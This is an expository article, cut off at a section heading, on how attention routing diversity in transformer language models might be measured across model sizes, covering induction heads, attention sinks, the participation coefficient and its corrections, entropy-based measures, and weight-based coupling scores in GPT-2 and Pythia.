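# How attention routing diversity changes with language model size

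## What attention routing is and what its diversity can mean

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all such models today use a design called the transformer, in which units called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Attention routing is the pattern of which positions and components pass information to which others, and routing diversity is how evenly these transfers are spread. Whether diversity changes as models get larger depends a good deal on what one counts as a transfer.

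### How a transformer moves information

A transformer operates on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, which splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 into "1" and "776". In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct token more probable.

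*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word and the full stop is one token, the text has nine tokens. The model has to predict what comes after the second "cat". A good guess is "sat", because it followed the first "cat".

Each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which computes nothing itself but which every layer reads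 from and adds to. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Two heads can therefore write to the stream in directions that do not overlap, and a later head may read one head's output and none of the other's.

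A head has two jobs, choosing where to read and choosing what to copy. For the first, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives each position a score. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. For the second job, the head multiplies the residual stream at the positions it reads from by two further matrices, V (value) and O (output), and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole operation in a form equivalent to this:

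output at position i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · V · O

The sum runs over all positions j up to i, x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and a(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j. The queries and keys affect the output only through a, while V and O determine what information is copied from each position. So two heads can have identical attention patterns but copy different information.

An induction head uses both jobs to complete the example. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from every position to the token just before it and copies that token forward. The residual stream at the first "sat" therefore contains "sat" and a trace of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head computes a query that matches keys indicating that the previous token was "cat". Only the position of the first "sat" has such a key, so it receives nearly all of the attention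 weight. The value and output matrices copy "sat" into the stream at the second "cat", which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The same procedure yields "on" one position later.

The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown twice, where knowledge of English does not help. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must make that token more probable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, describe the mechanism as particularly important for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn new associations from its input without changing its weights. Some heads use a looser match. Luger and colleagues describe a head in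 Claude Haiku 3.5 that, on reaching "gleam" in a poem, attends to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound but copies in the same way, making a line break more probable.

The first "cat" in the example has no earlier "cat" to match, but the attention weights must still sum to one, so the attention has to go to some token. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head without a match attends to the first token and does nothing. That token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives much attention but contributes little content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the first token often gets more than half of the final token's attention in every layer except the lowest two. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink by the mismatch between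 the attention a token receives and the information it offers, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the positions in a 64-token text give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. The paper concedes that no principle determines this threshold. It also finds that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so a large attention weight there moves little information. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work on models that handle images and text, reporting that the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the output. Either way, the share of attention a token gets is an unreliable guide to how much information a head takes from it.

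### What grows when a model grows

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights, in millions (M) or billions (B). Developers can add parameters by widening the residual stream, stacking more layers or putting more heads in each layer, and they usually increase the training data as well. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous generation, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Comparing a small old model with a large new one therefore mixes several changes.

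Researchers try to limit the problem by using a size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ as little as possible except in size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a ladder of four models from 124M to 1.5B parameters. Pythia is a longer ladder built for this sort of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes from 70M to 12B parameters on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each.

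Even in the Pythia models, the dimensions do not all increase together. The table gives the shapes of some models. The total number of heads is the number of layers multiplied by the heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
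| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 448 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |

Pythia-1.0B has a third as many heads as Pythia-410M because it is wider but shallower. Between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, the number of layers and heads stays the same while the width rises from 2,560 to 4,096. Anything that depends on the number of heads could therefore fall or stay flat even when the parameter count more than doubles. Some models outside these model series have more heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 88 layers of 96 heads, or 8,448 heads in total, for the 123B model Mistral-Large.

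Qwen3 is attractive because its six standard models run in fairly even steps from 0.6B to 32B, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for studies of scale on that ground. It is a less clean ladder than Pythia, though. The Qwen Team trained the finished versions of the smaller models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and the two smallest models accept shorter texts than the rest. (Several Qwen3 heads also share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention; the table counts every head that has its own queries.)

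### Four quantities under one name

Routing diversity has no single technical definition. At least four quantities can pass under the name, and each has its own unit.

The most direct meaning of diversity is the spread of one head's attention over tokens. At the second "cat", the induction head puts nearly all its weight on one of the nine tokens, whereas a head that averaged the whole sentence would put a ninth on each. The spread depends on the text as well as the head, since the same induction head would have nothing to match in a sentence without repetition and would attend to the sink.

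Diversity can also mean how much heads differ from one another. A model of any size would have little diversity in this sense if every head attended to the previous token. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as a difference, because heads can differ in where they attend and in what they copy. A comparison on one kind of text may also miss what heads do on another. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviours: it links the two halves of a year such as 1776, it links the pieces of long words, and it attends from one line break to an earlier one. Prose without dates or line breaks would reveal only some of these behaviours.

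Diversity can also be measured without reference to tokens, by treating the heads as nodes of a graph and drawing an edge between any two that are strongly related. Such a graph often has communities, which are groups of nodes connected more strongly to each other than to the rest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) builds such a graph for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with edges between heads whose writing and reading directions line up unusually well, and uses an algorithm to divide it into five communities. A head's diversity is then how widely its connections spread over the communities. The participation coefficient measures this as one minus the sum of the squared shares of the head's connection weight in each community. A head with all its edges inside one community scores zero, even if it attends to every token in the text.

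Finally, diversity can mean the number of heads that carry a task. Researchers call the set of components behind a particular behaviour a circuit. The simplest circuit for induction needs two heads, the previous-token head and the induction head. Wang mentions a larger circuit that earlier researchers traced by hand in GPT-2, in which about two dozen heads together identify the indirect object of a sentence, the person to whom someone gives something. The count depends on the task as much as on the model, and also on how large an effect a head must have to be included.

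A toy model shows how easily these quantities can diverge. It has four heads, A, B, C and D, and reads a text of four tokens. The task needs information from all four tokens. In the first version, A attends only to the first token, B only to the second, C only to the third and D only to the fourth. Each head supplies a quarter of the required information, so the task fails if any head is removed. A connects only to B, and C only to D, so the graph has two communities of two heads each.

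In version two, every head spreads its attention equally over the four tokens, so any token can now collect all the information. Suppose that after training only A passes it on to the answer, and that each head keeps 60 per cent of its connection weight inside its old pair and sends the other 40 per cent to the other pair. The two communities remain, but they are less sharply separated.

| Quantity | Version one | Version two | Change |
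|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that one head attends to | 1 | 4 | rises |
| Difference between the heads' attention patterns | complete | none | falls |
| Split of a head's connections between the communities | 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 | more even |
| Heads that carry the task | 4 | 1 | falls |

Measuring attention over tokens would correctly show that routing had become more diverse, while comparing the heads with each other would correctly show that it had become less diverse. The quantities also don't have to change in these pairs. Combining version two's attention patterns with version one's connections would keep the spread of attention over tokens at its maximum but return the spread over communities to zero.

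To ask whether attention routing diversity changes regularly with language model size, we therefore have to specify whether we mean the spread over tokens, the difference between heads, the spread over communities or the number of task heads. Whether capability changes regularly with size is a separate question. In the Qwen Team's own tests, the 14B Qwen3 model, before its final stages of training, performs about as well as the 32B model of the previous generation.

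Even a regular change with size might not mean anything, since some change happens automatically as models grow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head sits in an earlier layer than the other and could pass information to it. Pythia-12B has ten times as many heads and about a million such pairs. A larger model might show more connections, or more heads active on a task, only because it has more heads and pairs. A trend can count as evidence about how the parts of a model work together only if it exceeds what this increase alone would produce.

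## How routing diversity is measured

To measure routing diversity, researchers usually divide a total, such as a head's attention from one position or the weight of all its connections, into the shares that go to each token or community. A formula then turns the shares into a single number. Most of these formulas depend on the number of shares as well as their sizes, and the number of shares can change with model size.

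### The participation coefficient

The participation coefficient comes from *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* (Guimerà and Amaral, 2005), a study of the chemistry of twelve organisms. Its nodes are metabolites, the substances that take part in a cell's reactions, and a link joins two metabolites if some reaction turns one into the other. An algorithm first sorts the nodes into communities, which the paper calls modules. Each node then gets the score

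P = 1 − Σ (k_c / k)²

where k is the node's number of links, k_c is the number that lead to community c, and the sum runs over all communities. In a graph with weighted edges, such as most head graphs, sums of weights replace the counts.

If a head's connections have a total weight of 10, with 6 inside its own community and 2 going to each of two others, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Then P = 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. Cajic, Agius and colleagues (2023), in *On the information-theoretic formulation of network participation*, interpret P as a probability. If we pick two of the head's connections at random, in proportion to their weight and allowing the same one twice, there is a 56 per cent chance that they lead to different communities.

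P takes no account of how strongly a head is connected, since weights of 60, 20 and 20 would also give 0.56. Guimerà and Amaral therefore pair it with the within-module z-score:

z = (κ − average κ) / standard deviation of κ

Here κ is the weight of a node's connections inside its own community, and the average and standard deviation are those of κ across all the nodes in that community. If the heads in our example's community have an average κ of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, our head has a z-score of 2.

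Together, the two numbers assign every node one of seven roles.

| Role | z | P |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral | below 2.5 | 0.05 or less |
| Peripheral | below 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| Non-hub connector | below 2.5 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Non-hub kinless | below 2.5 | above 0.80 |
| Provincial hub | 2.5 or more | 0.30 or less |
| Connector hub | 2.5 or more | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Kinless hub | 2.5 or more | above 0.75 |

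A provincial hub has many connections, nearly all within its own community. A connector has many of its connections in other communities, and a kinless node spreads its connections so evenly across communities that it can hardly be assigned to one. The head in our example is peripheral. Guimerà and Amaral describe the cut-offs as heuristic, so a head just above 0.62 is not different in kind from one just below it.

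In the metabolic networks, metabolites that connect several communities through only a few links were more conserved across species than provincial hubs, which have more links. The suggested explanation is that a community can often work around the loss of a local hub, while the loss of a connector may cut communities off from each other. This is decent evidence that, at least in metabolism, P captures a kind of importance that counting links misses. Neuroscientists interpret P similarly, and *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes brain regions with high participation as bridges that regulate the flow of information between modules. But the formula doesn't measure flow. A head could have evenly spread connections and rarely use most of them, which matters for the researchers who have since computed P for the parts of transformers.

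### The number of communities

Suppose we rerun the algorithm with a finer setting, and it splits each of the two small communities in half. If the head's connections divide evenly, its weights become 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and P rises to 0.60. If the algorithm splits the large community too, the weights become 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and P rises to 0.78. Our peripheral head is now classified as a non-hub connector (assuming its z-score stays below 2.5), even though the model and its routing have not changed.

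The number of communities also sets a ceiling. With K communities, P is highest when each has a share of 1/K, which gives

maximum P = 1 − K · (1/K)² = 1 − 1/K

The maximum value of P is 0.67 for three communities and 0.90 for ten. In a ten-community graph, a head with half its connections in one community and the rest spread evenly over the other nine scores 0.72, which is higher than any head in a three-community graph can score. So if larger models tend to have more communities, their raw values of P may be higher for that reason alone.

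The ceiling can also make some roles impossible to assign. *GIANT*, which describes software for this kind of analysis, gives the example of a protein network with four communities, where P cannot exceed 0.75 and the standard formula finds no kinless nodes. Wang's map of GPT-2 small has five communities, so no head in it can have a P above 0.80. Guimerà and Amaral's own networks had 15 communities on average, which gives a ceiling of 0.93, and their cut-offs suit such networks.

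Small communities also limit the z-score. In a group of n nodes, no value can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. For seven nodes that limit is 2.45, which is below the hub threshold, so a community of seven heads can never contain a hub. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so dividing them into seven communities would leave most or all of the communities too small to contain a hub. Pythia-12B, with 1,440 heads, would not have this problem.

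The number of communities found in a model depends partly on the method. Most algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, meaning the one in which connections inside communities most exceed what the nodes' overall connectedness would predict. A resolution setting scales the predicted amount, and raising it produces more and smaller communities. Some algorithms also use random steps, so their results can vary even at the same setting. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, ran a common one 1,000 times at one setting on a roundworm's nervous system and found 6.02 communities on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Going from five communities to seven raises the maximum participation coefficient from 0.80 to 0.86, which could easily be as large as the trend a researcher hopes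 to find.

### Correcting the coefficient

Dividing P by its ceiling, an option that Cajic and colleagues mention, gives a perfectly even head a score of 1 whatever the number of communities. Our head starts at 0.56 / 0.67 = 0.84. Splitting the small communities lowers its score to 0.75, and splitting the large one raises it to 0.94, so the score still depends on where the boundaries run.

Pedersen and colleagues address a different problem, the unequal size of communities. A node in a large community has many possible partners within it, so its P tends to be low even if it has many connections to other communities. In a network of the world's 500 busiest airports, eight of the ten airports with the highest P were in the smallest community, which covered Central and South America.

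Their correction uses a null model, a randomised network that shows what value to expect by chance. The method keeps the original communities, but rewires the edges at random so that every node keeps its number of connections. After 1,000 rewired networks, it takes the median number of connections from the node to each community, r_c, and computes

corrected P = 1 − √( ½ · Σ ((k_c − r_c) / k)² )

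A node scores high if its connections are close to what chance would produce. With the correction, New York's JFK airport rises from 0.61 to 0.85, and airports with many intercontinental flights move to the top of the list. The benefit varies with the resolution setting. In brain scans of 1,003 adults, community size accounted for much less of the variation in the corrected coefficient than in the original when the communities were few and large (a difference of 0.64 in squared rank correlation), but the difference was only 0.01 when they were many and small.

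To apply the formula to our head, we assume that the three original communities are equally well connected, so chance would give each a third of the head's weight. The corrected values are 0.77 at the start, 0.79 after the first split and 0.84 after the second. The increases are small mostly because the corrected scale is compressed. When every community splits in half, the sum under the root halves, as does the sum in the original formula. The correction therefore adjusts for unequal communities but does little to offset the effect of dividing them more finely.

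This method has other drawbacks. Under the same assumptions, a head with all its connections inside its own module scores 0.42 instead of zero. Pedersen and colleagues also warn that the rewiring becomes slow for networks of more than about 1,000 nodes, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads. A more basic problem for transformers is that ordinary rewiring could connect a head to one in an earlier layer, to which it cannot send information, so a null model for heads needs to preserve the order of the layers.

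A 2025 variant in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* divides each squared share by the number of nodes in the community. If our three communities have ten heads each, the head scores 1 − 0.44/10 = 0.956. Splitting a community evenly in two doesn't change the score, because each half has a quarter of the original squared share and half the nodes, so the two halves together contribute as much as the whole did.

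| The head's weights | P | P divided by its ceiling | Null-model correction | Size-normalised variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.956 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.956 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.956 |

However, the paper shows that if a node's connections within each community are equally strong, the variant equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of the individual connections. This formula doesn't depend on the communities, so the variant measures how widely a head connects to other heads rather than whether it bridges groups. The variant also has a maximum, which now depends on the number of heads.

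No formula removes every effect of the division into communities, so a comparison across model sizes needs either the same number of communities in each model or several divisions per model, with a null model for each division. A trend in P that appears at one resolution and vanishes at another reflects the community-detection algorithm more than the routing.

### Measuring attention patterns

The same arithmetic works for tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention from one position over three tokens in shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1 / 0.44 = 2.27. The attention is as concentrated as if the head attended equally to 2.27 tokens. The result ranges from 1 for a head that attends to a single token to T for a head that attends equally to T tokens. Despite the similar name, this is not the participation coefficient, though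 for the same shares it equals 1 / (1 − P). (The head participation rate is different again: it is the proportion of a model's heads that belong to the circuit for a task.)

Another effective number comes from the Shannon entropy, −Σ p · ln p, where p stands for each share. For our head the entropy is 0.95, and raising e to that power gives 2.59 tokens. This is higher than the participation ratio, which squares the shares and so gives small ones less weight. The gap is small here, but attention sinks can make it much larger. If a head puts half its attention on the first token and spreads the other half evenly over 100 more, its participation ratio is 4, while its entropy-based number is 20. Researchers could therefore describe the same head as narrow or broad, depending on which measure they use.

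Both numbers also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If every token were split in two and its attention divided equally between the halves, both numbers would double. The Pythia models all process the same tokens, so this does not affect comparisons among them, but it can affect comparisons between model families, which often divide the same sentence differently.

Entropy can also replace P for communities. Cajic and colleagues call this measure participation entropy and show that P is a first-order approximation to it. With more than two communities, the two measures can rank nodes differently, and the possible disagreement grows with the number of communities. They prefer entropy because it also handles nodes with two labels, such as a head's layer and community. For these labels, conditional participation entropy measures how uncertain we remain about the community of the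 head at the other end of a connection once we know that head's layer. If the communities are blocks of neighbouring layers, this entropy is zero, and an apparent bridge between communities is only a head with connections at several depths. This would be a useful check on head graphs, but Cajic and colleagues propose the measure without testing it on data.

Entropy and the participation ratio measure attention from one position at a time. Effective rank treats a head's attention as a matrix, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. The matrix's singular values give its strength along independent directions. Effective rank converts these values into shares of their total and applies the entropy formula, so singular values of 6, 2 and 2 would give 2.59 again. Here the result is the effective number of independent attention patterns rather than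 tokens.

A head can have a high participation ratio and a low effective rank, or the reverse. If every position attends equally to all T tokens, each row has the largest possible participation ratio, T, but all the rows are the same, so the effective rank is 1. If every position attends only to itself, the participation ratio is 1 and the effective rank is T. In GPT-2 and Pythia, positions cannot attend to later tokens, so the rows differ even when a head attends equally to every available token. A high effective rank in these models may partly reflect that restriction.

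The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two heads' attention patterns differ. It is the entropy of their average pattern minus the average of their entropies. Suppose one head has shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 over three tokens, and another has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their participation ratios and entropies are identical, although they favour different tokens. Their average pattern is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which has an entropy of 1.05, while each head has an entropy of 0.95, so the divergence is about 0.10. It would be zero for identical patterns and 0.69 for patterns with no token in common. Averaging over all pairs of heads gives a value for a layer or a model. A low average doesn't necessarily mean that the heads are redundant, because they can copy different information from the same tokens.

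Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, argue that entropy and the participation ratio are poor choices altogether. They use the renormalisation group, a method from physics for working out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. They trained small transformers, with six layers and one head per layer, on random sequences made from 16 distinct symbols. In some sequences, symbols more than about five steps apart were almost unrelated, while in others the connection lasted for about thirty steps.

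They reasoned that if attention matters more for the long-range sequences, a good measure of its complexity should grow faster with text length on those sequences. They used texts of 16 to 128 symbols and fitted each measure to a power of the length T.

| Measure | Exponent, short-range sequences | Exponent, long-range sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Participation ratio | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
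| Effective rank | 0.20 in the first layer, near 0 in the last three | 0.31 to 0.43 |

Only effective rank clearly separates the two cases. Haggi-Mani and Rish argue that the participation ratio fails because of softmax. Even if a head uses only a few tokens, softmax leaves small weights on the rest, and these add up as the text gets longer, raising the participation ratio. They reject entropy because it depends only on the attention weights, so it is the same whether the tokens carry useful information or noise.

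The experiment supports effective rank for their purpose, but the case against entropy and the participation ratio is weaker than it looks. Perfectly uniform attention would give exponents of 0.27 for entropy and 1 for the participation ratio over these text lengths, so the heads in both models may have been close to uniform, unlike an induction head that has found its match. The complaint about entropy also applies to effective rank, since both depend only on the attention weights. The automatic growth with text length matters less when models of different sizes read the same texts. Entropy can still be compared across model sizes if the text length is fixed, but values from 128-token texts should not be compared with values from 4,096-token texts.

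### What a head graph has to specify

Attention patterns come straight from the model, but researchers have to construct a head graph. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous submission to a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a "graph contract", a list of what researchers should declare when they construct one. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. It mainly argues that a transformer has many possible graphs, so claims about "the" graph may only describe how someone processed the data.

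Representing a model as a graph requires choosing the nodes, which can be heads, neurons, whole layers or something else, and then choosing what the edges represent. There are at least three kinds of edges. Structural edges come from comparing weights, as in Wang's map of GPT-2 small. Functional edges connect heads that are active together. Two heads may be active together because a third drives both, so a functional edge need not mean that either sends anything to the other. Effective edges show what happens to one head when an experimenter changes another, for example by activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another.

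The remaining choices can also change P greatly. Suppose our head has an incoming edge of weight 6 from a head in its own community, two outgoing edges of weight 1 to a second community, and two outgoing edges of weight −1 to a third. A negative weight means that the head suppresses the other head's activity. P can take any of the following values, depending on the choices we make.

| Choice | Weights by community | P |
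|---|---|---|
| Ignore signs and direction | 6, 2, 2 | 0.56 |
| Keep only positive edges | 6, 2, 0 | 0.38 |
| Keep only outgoing edges, ignoring signs | 0, 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| Keep only incoming edges | 6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Count edges and ignore their weights | 1, 2, 2 | 0.64 |
| Drop edges weaker than 2 | 6, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each of these choices can be reasonable. Keeping only outgoing edges, for instance, makes sense when studying where a head sends information. But a researcher who tries several options and reports the one that shows a trend can find a trend in almost anything. *A Path Already Walked* calls this freedom the main methodological risk and recommends that papers show how sensitive their results are to the threshold.

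Density, the proportion of possible edges that a graph contains, is especially hard to compare across models of different sizes, because density and connections per head cannot both stay the same when the number of heads changes. If we keep the strongest 10 per cent of edges, a head in GPT-2 small has about 14 connections on average, and a head in Pythia-12B has about 144. If we instead keep 14 connections per head in both, the larger graph is about a tenth as dense. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) warns that direct comparisons between networks that differ in size or density can produce spurious results. Forcing the numbers to match may also add meaningless connections or remove real ones.

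The contract should also specify the prompts, at least for functional and effective edges, which can change with the text. Finally, it should specify a null model that preserves the architecture, the density, the number of connections per node and the order of the layers. For the participation coefficient, *A Path Already Walked* also calls for a stable division into communities.

The paper also sketches a first experiment. It would use heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, fix the density before anyone computes a graph measure, and then test whether the measure predicts the effects of patching on new prompts. The claim would fail if the measure matched the null model or if it predicted no better than simply counting components. This last condition is a demanding one for claims about size, since larger models nearly always have more components to count. (The participation coefficient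 appears in the paper's list of useful measures, but not among the eight tests that it proposes.)

### Whether a head is the right node

All this assumes that a head is a sensible unit. Many interpretability researchers think the real units are features, meaningful properties that a model represents, such as "this word continues a repeated phrase". If one feature uses several heads and one head serves many features, a graph of heads may misrepresent what is connected to what. This sharing is called attention superposition.

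*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a substitute trained to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The substitute has 100,000 features, each of which moves information using its own mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. In a restricted version, each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the original layer equally well, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

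The team also looked for features shared between layers. They trained one set of features on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate sets for each layer. The joint set needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that some features span both layers.

The unrestricted substitute was bound to have some advantage because it can do everything the restricted one can, so the evidence is the size of the gap, along with the less coherent features. The paper presents its results as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

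If they are right, a head's P can make it look like a partial bridge between communities even when no information crosses from one to another through it. Suppose a head serves ten features of equal weight. Six connect only to the head's own community, two only to a second and two only to a third. The head has weights of 6, 2 and 2 and a P of 0.56, although each feature would score zero. A larger model could then have a higher average P because its heads serve a wider mixture of features, or a lower one because it has enough heads to separate them.

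However, the features don't seem to be spread over heads at random. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features rely mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and that several of these features often use nearly the same mixture of heads. Where that is true, a researcher could treat a group of similar heads as one node and check whether the result changes. Heads are also easier to work with, because anyone can locate and remove them, whereas features depend on the method that finds them. A statement such as "this head has connections in three communities" can therefore be true and testable even if the head serves many features, but it doesn't imply that any one computation spans all three.

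Another possible measure, based on superposition, is the participation ratio of each feature across heads. A feature that draws on three heads in proportions of 6, 2 and 2 has a participation ratio of 2.27 heads. Tracking this ratio across models of different sizes would show fairly directly whether larger models spread each feature over more heads. The results from an 18-layer transformer establish sharing at only one size, so they cannot show a trend.

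## Evidence from model weights

An attention head reads from the residual stream and writes to it through fixed matrices. A model's weights therefore show which heads could pass information to which others, without running the model on any text. This helps when comparing models of different sizes, because the result doesn't depend on the choice of prompts.

### The coupling coefficient

A later head can read an early head's output only if its reading directions overlap with the early head's writing directions. Wang measures how far they overlap with the coupling coefficient, which extends a score that Elhage and colleagues had applied to a few heads in small models:

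C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the early head's writing matrix, the product of its value and output matrices. R is a reading matrix of the later head, and ‖ ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by both norms keeps C the same when either matrix is scaled up. The later head can use what it reads in its keys, queries or values, so every pair of heads has three possible channels.

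Splitting each matrix into independent directions makes the formula easier to interpret. If p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight in its direction k, q_l is the writer's share in its direction l, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions, then

C² = Σ p_k · q_l · cos² θ_kl

In a stream with four dimensions, a writer might have 80 per cent of its squared weight in dimension 1 and the rest in dimension 2, while a reader has 80 per cent in dimension 1 and the rest in dimension 3. Only the shared dimension contributes, so C² = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reader that used only dimensions 3 and 4 would score zero.

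Unrelated heads also overlap a little by chance. In a stream of d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and the d axes add up to one. Since no axis is favoured, each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so its chance level is

E[C²] = 1/d

That is 0.25 in the example and 0.0013 in GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. The chance level is the same however the heads distribute their weight, but the variation around it is not:

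Var[C²] = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) · (Σ p_k² − 1/d) · (Σ q_l² − 1/d)

The sums of squared shares are familiar from the participation ratio. Heads that use many directions evenly have small sums, so their C² varies less by chance. Wang then expresses each channel's distance from chance in standard deviations:

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var[C²]

Wang calls a channel super-coupled if z is at least 2 and avoidant if z is −2 or lower, meaning that the two heads overlap less than random ones would. In a model with random weights, only 2 or 3 per cent of channels fall into either category.

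A pair can have a high z even when its connection is weak. For one pair in GPT-2 small that Wang examines closely, zero overlap would give a z of −36, so one standard deviation is about a thirty-sixth of the chance level. The pair's actual z is 15.7, which puts C² about 44 per cent above chance, at 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1. This pair would have counted as super-coupled at just 6 per cent above chance.

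### A census of seven models

Wang scored every eligible pair of heads in seven models. The table gives the percentages of super-coupled and avoidant channels, in that order, and the total percentage far from chance in either direction, averaged over the three channels.

| Model | Keys | Queries | Values | Far from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 | 89 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 | 82 |
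| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 | 85 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 | 81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 | 70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 | 76 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 | 80 |

The total far from chance falls and then partly recovers as model size increases in both GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-Neo-125M has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but its total is nine points lower. Two models of the same size can therefore differ about as much as models of different sizes in the same family.

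The avoidance share changes more regularly, falling with each increase in model size in all three channels and both families, except that it stays at 50 per cent for values between the two largest Pythia models. The super-coupled share for keys and values is higher in each family's largest model than in its smallest. For queries, it rises in GPT-2 and falls in Pythia.

Some of these changes could come from the test. Heads have 64 dimensions in Pythia-160m, 80 in Pythia-2.8B and 128 in Pythia-6.9B. Using more directions reduces chance variation, so a weaker overlap can reach a z of 2. This may explain part of the rise in super-coupled keys from 55 to 84 per cent between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which have the same number of heads. It is a poor explanation for the decline in avoidance, because a more sensitive test should also find more avoidant pairs. Avoidance also declines across the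 GPT-2 models, which all have 64-dimensional heads.

Training is another possible explanation. In Pythia-160m, no key or query channels were avoidant after 1,000 training steps, but by the end 27 per cent of key channels and 16 per cent of query channels were. Avoidance developed more slowly in Pythia-2.8B. After 4,000 steps, 9 per cent of its value channels were avoidant, compared with 45 per cent in Pythia-160m. All Pythia models train on the same amount of text, so the larger ones might be at an earlier stage. However, no share of avoidant channels in Pythia-2.8B changed by more than one percentage point over the last 15,000 of its 143,000 steps, which suggests that avoidance had levelled off. With only three models per family, a decline in avoidance with size is a reasonable hypothesis but not yet an established trend.

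### The communities of GPT-2 small

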